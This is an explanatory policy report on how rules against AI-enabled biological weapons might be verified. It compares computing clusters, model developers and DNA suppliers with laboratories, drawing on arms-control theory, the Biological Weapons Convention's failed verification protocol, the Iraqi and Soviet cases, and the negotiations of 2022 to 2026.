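# Verifying rules on AI-enabled biological weapons: computing clusters, model developers and DNA suppliers compared with laboratories

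## What makes a rule verifiable

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, supplementing the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of such weapons. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (*Biological Weapons Convention*), 189 states are parties and four more have signed. The Convention binds states, which must in turn prohibit biological weapons on their own territory. It has no inspectors, and later negotiations did not produce any. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and found no formal process for inspection or verification in the Convention, whereas separate agencies send inspectors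 to check compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

Rules on biological weapons are hard to verify in laboratories partly because the same equipment has peaceful and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological agent, so an inspector learns little from finding one. If the makers of a weapon rely on artificial intelligence, however, some of their work happens outside the laboratory, and governments could write rules for the computing clusters that train AI models, the companies that develop the models, and the suppliers of synthetic DNA.

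### From computing power to the laboratory

An AI-enabled biological weapon is one whose makers used an AI model to design the agent or guide the work. Making one takes five steps.

| Step | What happens there | Candidate chokepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Thousands of advanced chips in one cluster carry out the arithmetic that trains a model | Computing clusters |
| Model | A company or research group uses that computation, with data, to produce a trained model | Companies that develop frontier models |
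| Biological design | A user draws on the model for a DNA or protein design, or for advice on the practical work | None |
| Synthetic DNA | A supplier turns a sequence into physical DNA and ships it | DNA suppliers |
| Laboratory work | Staff build the agent, grow it, test it and prepare it for use | None: inspectors meet the Convention's old problem |

A chokepoint is a step that most routes to a capability must pass through and that few parties control. Whether computing clusters, model developers and DNA suppliers fit this definition depends on the evidence. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, need large clusters. Specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences, may need far less computing power, so a rule written for frontier models can miss them. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer can make its own DNA instead of ordering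 it from a supplier. Biological weapons also don't require AI. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed, long before today's models existed.

### Inspecting firms and verifying states

A domestic regulator has powers over a company that no foreign inspector has. It can refuse a licence, demand records, enter premises and prosecute. A company with something to hide faces a government that controls the police and the courts. When one state checks another, the government being checked may itself have something to hide. It also controls the domestic regulator, so a clean report from that regulator could be part of the deception.

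*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites United Nations usage, in which verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. (Computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected.) The UN definition does not specify where the information comes from, which is decisive when the parties are rivals. In the strict sense, verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule, without relying on that party's word.

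The Convention treats domestic control and international checking separately. Article IV requires each state to take the national measures needed to prevent biological weapons under its jurisdiction. Under Articles V and VI, the parties undertake to consult each other, and any of them may ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate an alleged breach. A state can pass every law Article IV calls for without making it easier for other states to tell whether its armed forces comply.

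An agreement can combine domestic regulation with international verification by having outsiders test the evidence that domestic authorities produce. In a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that Daley examines, national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and other evidence. If it finds a discrepancy, it requests managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Without outsiders, the same records would help enforce domestic regulation but would not verify a treaty. For example, a law on DNA orders might work well against a careless supplier or a terrorist customer but reveal nothing about a government that orders from a supplier it owns.

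### Banning weapons and regulating inputs

The Convention defines what it bans largely by purpose. Biological agents fall under Article I when their type and quantity have no peaceful justification, so the same culture can be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons programme. An inspector has to judge what the owner intends to do with it. A rule on inputs can avoid much of that judgement. If the law bars anyone from starting an undeclared training run above a stated number of operations, or bars suppliers from shipping DNA before screening the order, an inspector can establish a breach without knowing anyone's intentions.

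Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a nuclear example to show that how easily a ban can be verified depends on which activity it covers. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, would send inspectors to reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. These are large and few, they work slowly, and their output is hard to disguise. If states could produce the material freely and the ban covered only turning it into a weapon, inspectors would have to visit more places and look harder to reach the same confidence. That last stage is small and quick, could take place at any of many military bases, and can pass for the testing of conventional explosives.

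Rules on inputs are easier to check, but the checks prove less about whether anyone is building a weapon. A company can break a declaration rule when nobody is building one, and a weapon-maker can comply with every input rule by taking another route. Input rules also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have limited mechanised armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to see, but each country would have lost the civilian use of vehicles. Coe and Vaynman leave such losses out of their model and call for more research on agreements of this kind. A duty to declare or to screen is much less burdensome than a ban, which is one reason to prefer it, but it leaves the input available to anyone willing to lie.

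### Enough monitoring, but not too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although many of them would have been better off with an agreement to spend less. Coe and Vaynman think such agreements are hard to reach partly because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete in their view because a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

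They set this out in a model with two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with war, sanctions or arming of its own. In each period B can spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. If B tries and has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. B will keep its promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight the states give to the next period relative to the present, S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is what B gains from being armed compared with being caught and punished. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is its expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, τ_min, which rises when B can arm quickly or when the new weapon would matter greatly. If A can reach τ_min with its own satellites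 and spies, the states can make a deal without inspections.

If it cannot, B must open its territory, and a second limit applies. More openness improves A's prospects in a conflict. Above some level, τ_max, what A could gain by exploiting its knowledge and what B could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming add up to more than the deal has to offer. One side or the other will then prefer to break it. An agreement that relies on inspection therefore needs a level of monitoring τ such that

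τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

No such level exists when τ_min is greater than τ_max, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure A would reveal more than B can tolerate. The model implies that if inspection exposed nothing of military use, the states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

Two of the model's simplifying assumptions fit biology poorly. The first is that A learns at once if B succeeds in arming, because a newly armed state will want to show its strength and bargain with it. The Soviet biological programme, however, stayed secret for years. Where success can stay hidden, a deal depends more on monitoring, and the minimum level of monitoring needed is probably higher than the inequality implies. The second assumption is that monitoring never accuses an innocent party. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate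 of false alarms would change little but that a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain. A high rate is a real possibility where ordinary research resembles weapons research.

The historical evidence is strongest where an obstacle to agreement was later removed. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials came to see that they could not accept such inspections of their own plants either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections, and the two countries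 then agreed to the treaty.

Verification failed in Iraq even though the country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Iraq obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam Hussein also lived in them. The Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him, at a time when the United States was helping his domestic opponents. Inspections that could have settled the weapons question would also have helped those opponents, but the United States took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

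The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study, which also include the one among the great powers between the world wars, account for almost 40% of global military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not the share of arming that the theory explains. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off accounts for a substantial part of the failures.

### Distinguishability and integration

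Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology affect the minimum monitoring an agreement needs and the maximum its parties will accept. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. It depends on physical appearance, whether military and civilian versions come from the same development process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Low distinguishability raises the minimum. The second, integration, is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry and in other military work. It tends to be high where a technology is cheap and has many uses. High integration lowers the maximum because each inspection becomes more dangerous to the inspected party, whose unrelated secrets inspectors could see nearby.

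They rated 24 military technologies as high or low on each property. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 episodes: long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology. States reached agreements with few obstacles | 16 episodes, among them warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
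| Hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, among them nuclear and chemical technology and biotechnology before 1953. Agreements in three, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970, biotechnology after 1953. Almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows that how closely a technology is tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces matters as much as whether its civilian and military uses look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. States have accepted that access because nuclear plants stand apart from other industry and military activity. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use them to steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military danger. Anti-satellite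 weapons were harder to isolate. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and satellites served both ordinary military operations and commerce. American officials concluded that a ban would need inspections that would reveal too much, and talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the bottom right-hand cell. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their argument because it has no means of verification. A critic could say it shows that states will sometimes ban what they cannot check. Both readings are fair, but only Vaynman and Volpe's concerns verification.

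The ratings are judgements, and the comparison between chemistry and biology shows how much a conclusion can depend on them. The article describes both chemical and biological weapons as tools of specialised military units, with related civilian technology throughout industry, yet it rates chemical technology as low in integration and modern biotechnology as high. These ratings fit the outcome, since chemical weapons have an inspectorate that can arrive at short notice and biological weapons have none, but it is less clear whether they would have predicted it. Explanations also differ for why the strategic arms talks of the 1970s succeeded after a failure in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better satellites. The later article, which shares an author with theirs, gives more weight to changes in the rockets, since military missiles had moved into hardened silos and no longer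 looked like space launchers. Either change would have made cheating easier to see.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be one of the technologies that states cannot control by treaty, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. Their forecast concerns military applications of AI. It does not settle whether an inspector could check a training cluster or a DNA supplier's orders, because clusters and suppliers are physical sites with their own properties.

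### Six questions for any rule

The two theories take the controlled item as given. Assessing a rule on inputs also requires asking whether the input matters and for how long.

1. Is the step necessary? If a weapon-maker can do without it, even perfect inspection of the step says little about weapons.
2. Is it in few hands? A small number of sites lets inspectors visit a large share of them, and a small number of owners makes it easier to know whom the rule covers.
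3. Can an inspector tell forbidden use from permitted use? This is distinguishability, and it depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the technology. "No undeclared run above this size" is easier to check than "no run for weapons purposes".
4. What secrets does inspection expose? This is integration. Managed access can reduce the exposure, as the missile sensor did. The question weighs less on a domestic regulator, which may endanger trade secrets but is not a military rival.
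5. Does detection come in time? Mittelsteadt quotes the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that a state should detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Battleships took years to build, which gave the naval powers of the 1920s ample warning. Daley notes that an inspector who discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model has information but no warning.
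6. Will the chokepoint last? Space technology went from the easiest category to the hardest in little more than a decade. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is in Daley's view a defensible thing to monitor in the near term and not a permanent stand-in for what a model can do.

A poor answer to one question can cancel good answers to the rest. For example, a step that very few organizations control is of no use to a verifier if people can make a weapon without it.

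### What concentration is worth

An invented example shows how much the second and third questions can matter. Suppose that one site among N declared sites is in breach, where a declared site is one that the party has reported to the verifier. Inspectors choose n different sites at random, and a visit to the guilty site recognises the breach with probability q. The chance of detection is

P = q × n/N

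Suppose inspectors can make 40 visits among 10,000 laboratories, and q, the chance that a visit to a violating site reveals the violation, is 0.25 because laboratory work is hard to interpret. The chance of detection is then 0.25 × 40/10,000, or 0.1%. If they instead make 40 visits to 40 computing clusters, and q is 0.8 because the rule concerns something they can measure, the chance is 0.8 × 40/40, or 80%.

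The second figure is 800 times the first. A factor of 250 comes from concentration, because inspectors reach every cluster but only one laboratory in 250. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from easier recognition. Closing the gap with more inspectors would be expensive. Visiting all 10,000 laboratories once would raise the chance only to 25%, and passing 80% would take six visits to each, or 60,000 in all. That calculation also assumes that each visit is an independent chance to notice a violation, but a good disguise that fools the first inspector will probably fool later ones too.

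Inspectors would do better than random choice if they had intelligence to guide them. But inspectors might also do worse than the formula implies, because it doesn't account for the delay between a violation and an inspection. A visit in December may find no trace of a training run that ended in March, unless the cluster has kept records that nobody could alter.

The chance is zero for an undeclared site, because inspectors pick their random visits from the N declared sites. If there is an even chance that the breach takes place at an undeclared cluster, the 80% falls to 40%, and a government that can build such a cluster unnoticed has a strong reason to put the forbidden work there. Several serious violations have come to light through other means. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In Iran, according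 to Wasil and colleagues, an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors established the violation afterwards. A rule that relies on visits to declared sites therefore needs another way to find undeclared ones, and how hard that is depends on how much a hidden site must buy, consume and emit.

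## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections

A hidden biological weapons site uses ordinary supplies and little power, and emits almost nothing that a satellite can see. Inspectors would have to begin with laboratories and fermentation plants, which are numerous and most of which do legitimate work. Between 1992 and 2001, the parties to the Convention worked out in detail what inspectors might do at these sites, and they had a complete draft treaty when the United States rejected it. Talks on verification resumed after 2022 and have not finished.

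### Laboratories and the six questions

Laboratory work is the only step that no weapon-maker can skip, because someone has to grow or extract the agent whether or not an AI model helped to design it. In that respect, laboratories are a better place for inspectors than computing clusters, model developers or DNA suppliers, but they are poorly suited to inspection in almost every other respect.

Many organisations have the ingredients for biological weapons. Most of the pathogens that past weapons programmes used occur in nature. Anthrax lives in soil and plague in wild rodents. Hospitals and veterinary services isolate both, and research collections keep samples. Companies grow microbes in vessels called fermenters to make vaccines, antibiotics, food enzymes and pesticides. The people who run fermenters have most of the skills a weapons programme would need. Some knowledge is specific to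 weapons, such as how to keep an agent alive in the air, but it leaves few traces that an inspector could see.

Biological stocks are also easy to replace. A state that destroys its anthrax can keep a vial and regrow the stock from it, whereas replacing plutonium takes years. Many bacteria double in an hour or less when they have enough nutrients, and twenty doublings multiply a culture about a million times. A government therefore has little reason to hold a large stockpile in peacetime, and an inspector who finds no stockpile at a plant learns little about what the plant could produce next month.

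Recognising a breach is harder still, because whether the ban applies depends on the owner's purpose. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the negotiations in Geneva, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that this "general purpose criterion" keeps the treaty up to date as science changes, since it covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered.

Defensive research may differ from a weapons programme only in its purpose. Scientists test vaccines by exposing animals to the agent, often as an aerosol, and testing a detector requires a sample of what it is meant to detect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American defence officials had built a small germ plant from equipment on the open market to learn whether such a plant could be detected. The newspaper also reported that they planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain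 that Russian scientists had described. Officials called the work defensive, and it probably was, but an inspector who found the same plant and plan in Iraq would have reported a weapons programme.

Resemblance of this kind produces false alarms, which the earlier invented example of 10,000 laboratories left out. Suppose inspectors visit every laboratory once, have a 25% chance of recognising the single guilty one, and wrongly suspect 1% of the innocent ones. They would suspect about 100 innocent laboratories, and on average only about one suspect in 400 would be guilty. Clearing the innocent ones would require longer, more intrusive visits.

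Inspection visits would expose secrets. A drug company's production strain can be worth more than the building that houses it, and an inspector could carry it away on a swab. Biodefence laboratories hold results that show which agents a country cannot yet protect itself against. Inspection also keeps getting harder, because biotechnology has spread to more countries and companies in every decade since the Convention opened for signature.

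### A breach that lasted two decades

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the Convention's official texts, enlarged its biological weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat and the military laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of the programme's sites also did some civilian work, so their cover story was partly true.

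In April 1979 an anthrax accident killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological laboratory. When the United States raised the matter the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The Convention gave other governments no right to send anyone to the city, and the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council investigation.

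Better evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues were able to work in Sverdlovsk only after that. They reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory. The outbreak was public knowledge within months, but establishing its cause took 15 years and a change of regime.

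### The VEREX review and the trial visits

In 1987, the parties began exchanging information voluntarily, their first response to weak confidence in the treaty. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, only 58 states had ever sent in a return by 1993, out of more than 130 parties, and only 12 had done so in all seven rounds. Participation has since improved. CBW Events (2025) reported in December that 117 states had sent in returns for 2025, the sixth record year in a row. But parties report on themselves, and no one checks their returns.

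In September 1991 a review conference, where the parties assess the treaty about every five years, asked an Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts whether stronger measures would work. The group became known as VEREX, short for "verification experts", and its mandate covered only scientific and technical questions. It held four sessions between March 1992 and September 1993, and its *Report* (1993) lists 21 potential measures. Some could be done without visiting a site, such as reading scientific publications, collecting data on exports and taking satellite pictures. Others would send inspectors to a site to interview staff, examine equipment, audit records, take samples or check workers' medical histories. The most demanding was continuous monitoring by instruments or by staff stationed at the site.

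The experts judged each measure against six criteria, including how well it separated prohibited from permitted work, how much it would cost and how far it would compromise commercial confidentiality. They also tried out some combinations of measures. According to a summary archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1993), they concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that parties were keeping their obligations. They agreed that no single measure could be relied on to settle whether an activity was prohibited. Both supporters and opponents of inspection have quoted the VEREX report ever since, because it found that inspection would yield information but did not find that the information would be enough.

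Governments also held trial inspections. Britain ran them at pharmaceutical sites, Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant in 1993, and countries such as Australia and Brazil held others later in the decade. Inspectors could generally tell whether a plant matched its owner's description. Hosts found that they could protect most commercial secrets by covering equipment, agreeing on a route in advance and answering some questions instead of showing documents. The trials are evidence against the claim that inspections must ruin a company, but they are much weaker evidence that inspections catch cheating, because every host had volunteered and none was hiding a weapon.

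### The draft protocol and its rejection

All the parties at the last VEREX session accepted its report, and a majority then requested a conference to act on it. The BWC Special Conference met in Geneva in September 1994. The conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) noted that this was governments' first chance to add political considerations to the technical findings.

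They set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. Its mandate required the new measures to be reliable, cost-effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). It is hard to make a measure both reliable and non-intrusive when the technology can be understood only at close range. The negotiations lasted more than six years. In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a complete text of some 200 pages, with compromises on the points still in dispute. It would have created an international organisation to carry out three kinds of measure.

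| Measure | What the draft provided | How a violator might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Each state would report on its biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and work with listed agents | Leave out the site that matters |
| Visits | The organisation's staff would visit declared sites, some of them chosen at random, and the host would decide how much they saw | Keep the visitors out of the relevant rooms |
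| Investigations | A state could request an investigation of suspected use or of a suspect site, whether or not it was declared | Win time in the organisation's executive council, and clean up before the team arrives |

On 25 July 2001 the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol. The United States argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, because methods that had worked for other weapons did not suit biology and a violator would not declare its illegal sites. It also argued that visits would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. It feared that the protocol would threaten its export controls and the Australia Group, an informal body in which supplier countries coordinate such controls. Mahley added that redrafting would not help,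 because stronger measures would still fail to achieve their aim and would increase the danger to lawful American work.

That last argument is a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which any monitoring thorough enough to reassure anyone would be more than a party can accept. Critics replied that American negotiators had spent years narrowing the visits and were now rejecting the protocol as weak. Both points can be true, because a government that fears exposure will bargain for weak inspections and may then correctly conclude that they are not worth having.

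The Group worked by consensus and could not continue without the United States. That December the parties met for their next review conference, and on its last day the American delegation proposed ending the Group's mandate. That morning Munir Akram, who chaired the drafting committee, had released a draft final declaration, which Disarmament Diplomacy reproduced in *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002). The delegates never adopted the draft and suspended the conference for a year. Negotiations on a protocol have not resumed.

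### What intrusive inspection uncovered

While the diplomats were drafting, inspectors were visiting weapons programmes in two countries. The Soviet case began with Pasechnik's defection. In January 1991 American and British specialists toured four Biopreparat institutes, where they saw fermentation capacity and aerosol test chambers that no civilian purpose seemed to explain. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a staff member told them about work with smallpox, which senior officials then denied. The specialists left convinced that the programme was offensive, although they had found no weapon.

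A Soviet team visited American sites in December of the same year. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after his own defection that he had seen disused buildings and concluded that the United States had no offensive programme. By his account, Moscow still wanted a report saying that one existed. Governments decide for themselves how to interpret the evidence from such visits.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia formalised the visits in a joint statement. Teams went to non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to sites in the West, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of these, in Indiana, had begun as a wartime factory for biological weapons, which made the Russians suspicious of it. The visits strengthened the American drug industry's hostility to inspections just as the Ad Hoc Group started work. No Western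 team ever visited the Russian military laboratories, and the process had lapsed by the later 1990s. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in it, set out the lessons in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He regarded the outcome as a failure, although the early visits had revealed a lot.

Inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, that could go anywhere, take samples, fly its own aircraft and question officials, while sanctions punished Iraq for refusing. UNSCOM's first biological team arrived in August 1991. Iraq admitted only to some military research. Within weeks, inspectors visited Al Hakam, the main production site for anthrax and botulinum toxin, and were told it was an animal feed factory. They were suspicious but could not disprove this, so Al Hakam remained standing until 1996.

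UNSCOM exposed the cover story using records from foreign suppliers and governments, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. Confronted with these figures, it admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected five weeks later. The inspectors had already established the central fact before his defection, which often gets the credit for exposing the whole programme. They did so with sellers' records, which Iraq did not control, and with physical access that let them test Iraq's explanations.

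Few governments would accept inspections like UNSCOM's in Iraq. Iraq submitted to them because it had lost a war. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership, which confirmed what Iraq had alleged for years. The inspectors also could not prove that the weapons were gone. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 without witnesses or adequate records. Until then, Iraq seemed to be hiding weapons because it could not show that it had destroyed everything it had made.

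### Technology or politics

Vaynman and Volpe attribute the Convention's lack of inspectors to the technology itself, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely integrated into civilian life. Much of the record fits this explanation. Inspectors visited Iraq's Al Hakam plant several times without establishing that it made biological weapons, and the Soviet Union could have declared Biopreparat's institutes as vaccine developers. American administrations of both parties also reached the same view of the proposed verification protocol. In December 2009 the Obama administration told the other member states that it would not seek to revive the talks, although it had reversed many of its predecessor's other policies.

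The other explanation is political. At the 2022 review conference, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) blamed the lack of progress on "a longstanding political deadlock". The American chemical industry had helped to draft inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported that treaty, but the American drug industry opposed routine visits under the protocol, even though trial visits had shown that hosts could protect most of what mattered to them. The Pentagon wanted its biodefence work left alone. Iran and a number of developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, which Western suppliers would not give up. Russia pressed for lists of agents and threshold quantities, which other delegations thought would undermine a treaty whose prohibitions depend on the purpose for which an agent is held. The incoming administration of George W. Bush was sceptical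 of arms control treaties in general. Jez Littlewood's history of the negotiations, *A Failed Revolution* (2005), describes disagreements among the other governments that might have defeated the protocol even with American support.

James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and others argue that adequate verification was possible then and remains possible. No treaty's inspections catch every violation, but they argue that verification can still be adequate because a would-be violator has to worry about the combined effect of declarations, visits, intelligence and defectors. The tools have also improved. Genetic sequencing can help trace where a strain came from, and commercial satellites photograph sites that only superpowers could once see. Sceptics answer that better tools mostly help inspectors who already know where to look.

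The Iraqi case supports Revill's side on investigations. Inspectors who had a suspect, access and suppliers' records exposed a programme that Iraq was working hard to hide. The case offers less support for random, non-confrontational visits to declared sites, which were the most disputed part of the protocol. The technology explains why those visits would have been weak against a determined state, but politics better explains why the parties ended up with no declarations or investigations either, when the same states had accepted both for chemical weapons. A Dutch statement to the current negotiations, *BTWC Working Group*, quotes a summary of the choice governments face: "how much to pay for what levels of effectiveness".

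### Maximum-containment laboratories

Work on the most dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, is concentrated in a small number of biosafety level 4 laboratories, which have sealed rooms, filtered air and protective suits. Global BioLabs, a project at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 in operation in 2023 and 18 more planned or under construction, across 27 countries. Forty visits a year would cover most of them. These laboratories are expensive and hard to disguise, and the convention's parties already list them in their voluntary returns. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the known stocks of smallpox virus, and World Health Organization teams inspect both every two years for safety and security.

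A weapons programme does not need a maximum-containment (level 4) laboratory. High containment protects staff and neighbours, and a government that wants a weapon may care less about their safety. It can vaccinate its workers, accept some accidents or choose an agent that needs less protection. Even ordinary safety rules do not require level 4 for anthrax, which both the Soviet Union and Iraq turned into weapons. Iraq made it at Al Hakam without a maximum-containment laboratory. Level 3 laboratories are far more common. The US Government Accountability Office found 1,362 registered in the United States alone in 2008.

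Inspecting level 4 laboratories would still make it harder to hide weapons work on Ebola or smallpox inside a respected institute, as happened at Vector. But a government could open all its level 4 laboratories to inspectors and still run a weapons programme in an ordinary fermentation plant.

### The Working Group since 2022

The parties returned to verification at the review conference of December 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said the decision had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock". The group covers seven subjects, one of which is compliance and verification. It decides by consensus and can recommend measures, including legally binding ones, but cannot adopt them. The parties hoped for a report by the end of 2025. Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft when the group's seventh session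 closed that December, according to CBW Events (2025).

Negotiations moved faster in 2026. At the end of the ninth session, on 21 August, the chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, announced that 93.5% of the text had formal or informal agreement. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, he compared the work to climbing the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem. The percentage is a share of the words, so it doesn't show how hard the remaining issues will be to settle, and even the agreed passages are provisional. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that delegates accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole text, and are not bound by any paragraph if they don't.

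As of early October 2026, there is no agreed report. The tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December, and CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) counts five working days before the mandate expires. Several of the open disputes have little to do with inspectors, including those over the role of consensus in the new bodies, who may pay into a fund for international cooperation, and trade sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as deeply contested, as they also were in 2001. Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, and the United States has resisted particular passages.

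The October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes another working group, open to any party, to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". The new group would examine on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, rapid investigations of alleged breaches and the possible creation of a permanent agency. The methods should produce timely, credible evidence without harming national security or intellectual property, and the 1994 mandate included the same two requirements. The draft does not require any state to admit an inspector.

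By February 2026 all the parties accepted that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up this body. They have since argued about its terms. In August the United States, which has separately proposed using AI to help verify the Convention, questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Other delegations have maintained since 2022 that no effective verification system can be voluntary. The United States also wanted to limit the discussion to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy or convert existing ones. Many others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises cooperation on peaceful biology. Late in the August session a Dutch mediator found compromise wording based on the prohibitions in Article I, and delegates agreed to almost all the remaining sub-paragraphs.

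If the December session succeeds, the parties would still have to adopt the plan in 2027. Under the October 2025 draft, the new body would then report to the following review conference, due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. Inspections would need a further agreement and, to be binding, ratification by each state. Bencini has warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if the December session fails. Some delegates already talk privately of moving the work to the Geneva Protocol, under which governments could improve investigations of alleged use but not checks on development or stockpiling.

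## Checking computing clusters

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city, and very few factories can make the chips. A verifier can therefore start from the equipment, which is not possible with fermenters. To check a ban on undeclared training runs above a stated size, a verifier would count chips as they leave the factories, match them to declared sites, look for undeclared sites, and then find out what the declared chips are running. Governments could start on the first two tasks with existing tools, but the last depends largely on equipment that nobody has built yet.

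### How big a training run is

The number of chips that a run needs follows from its size:

chips needed = training compute / (speed per chip × utilisation × time)

An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. At 40% utilisation, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips.

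Each H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts a data centre's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips, because servers and cooling also need power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run needs about 45 megawatts. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $1 billion.

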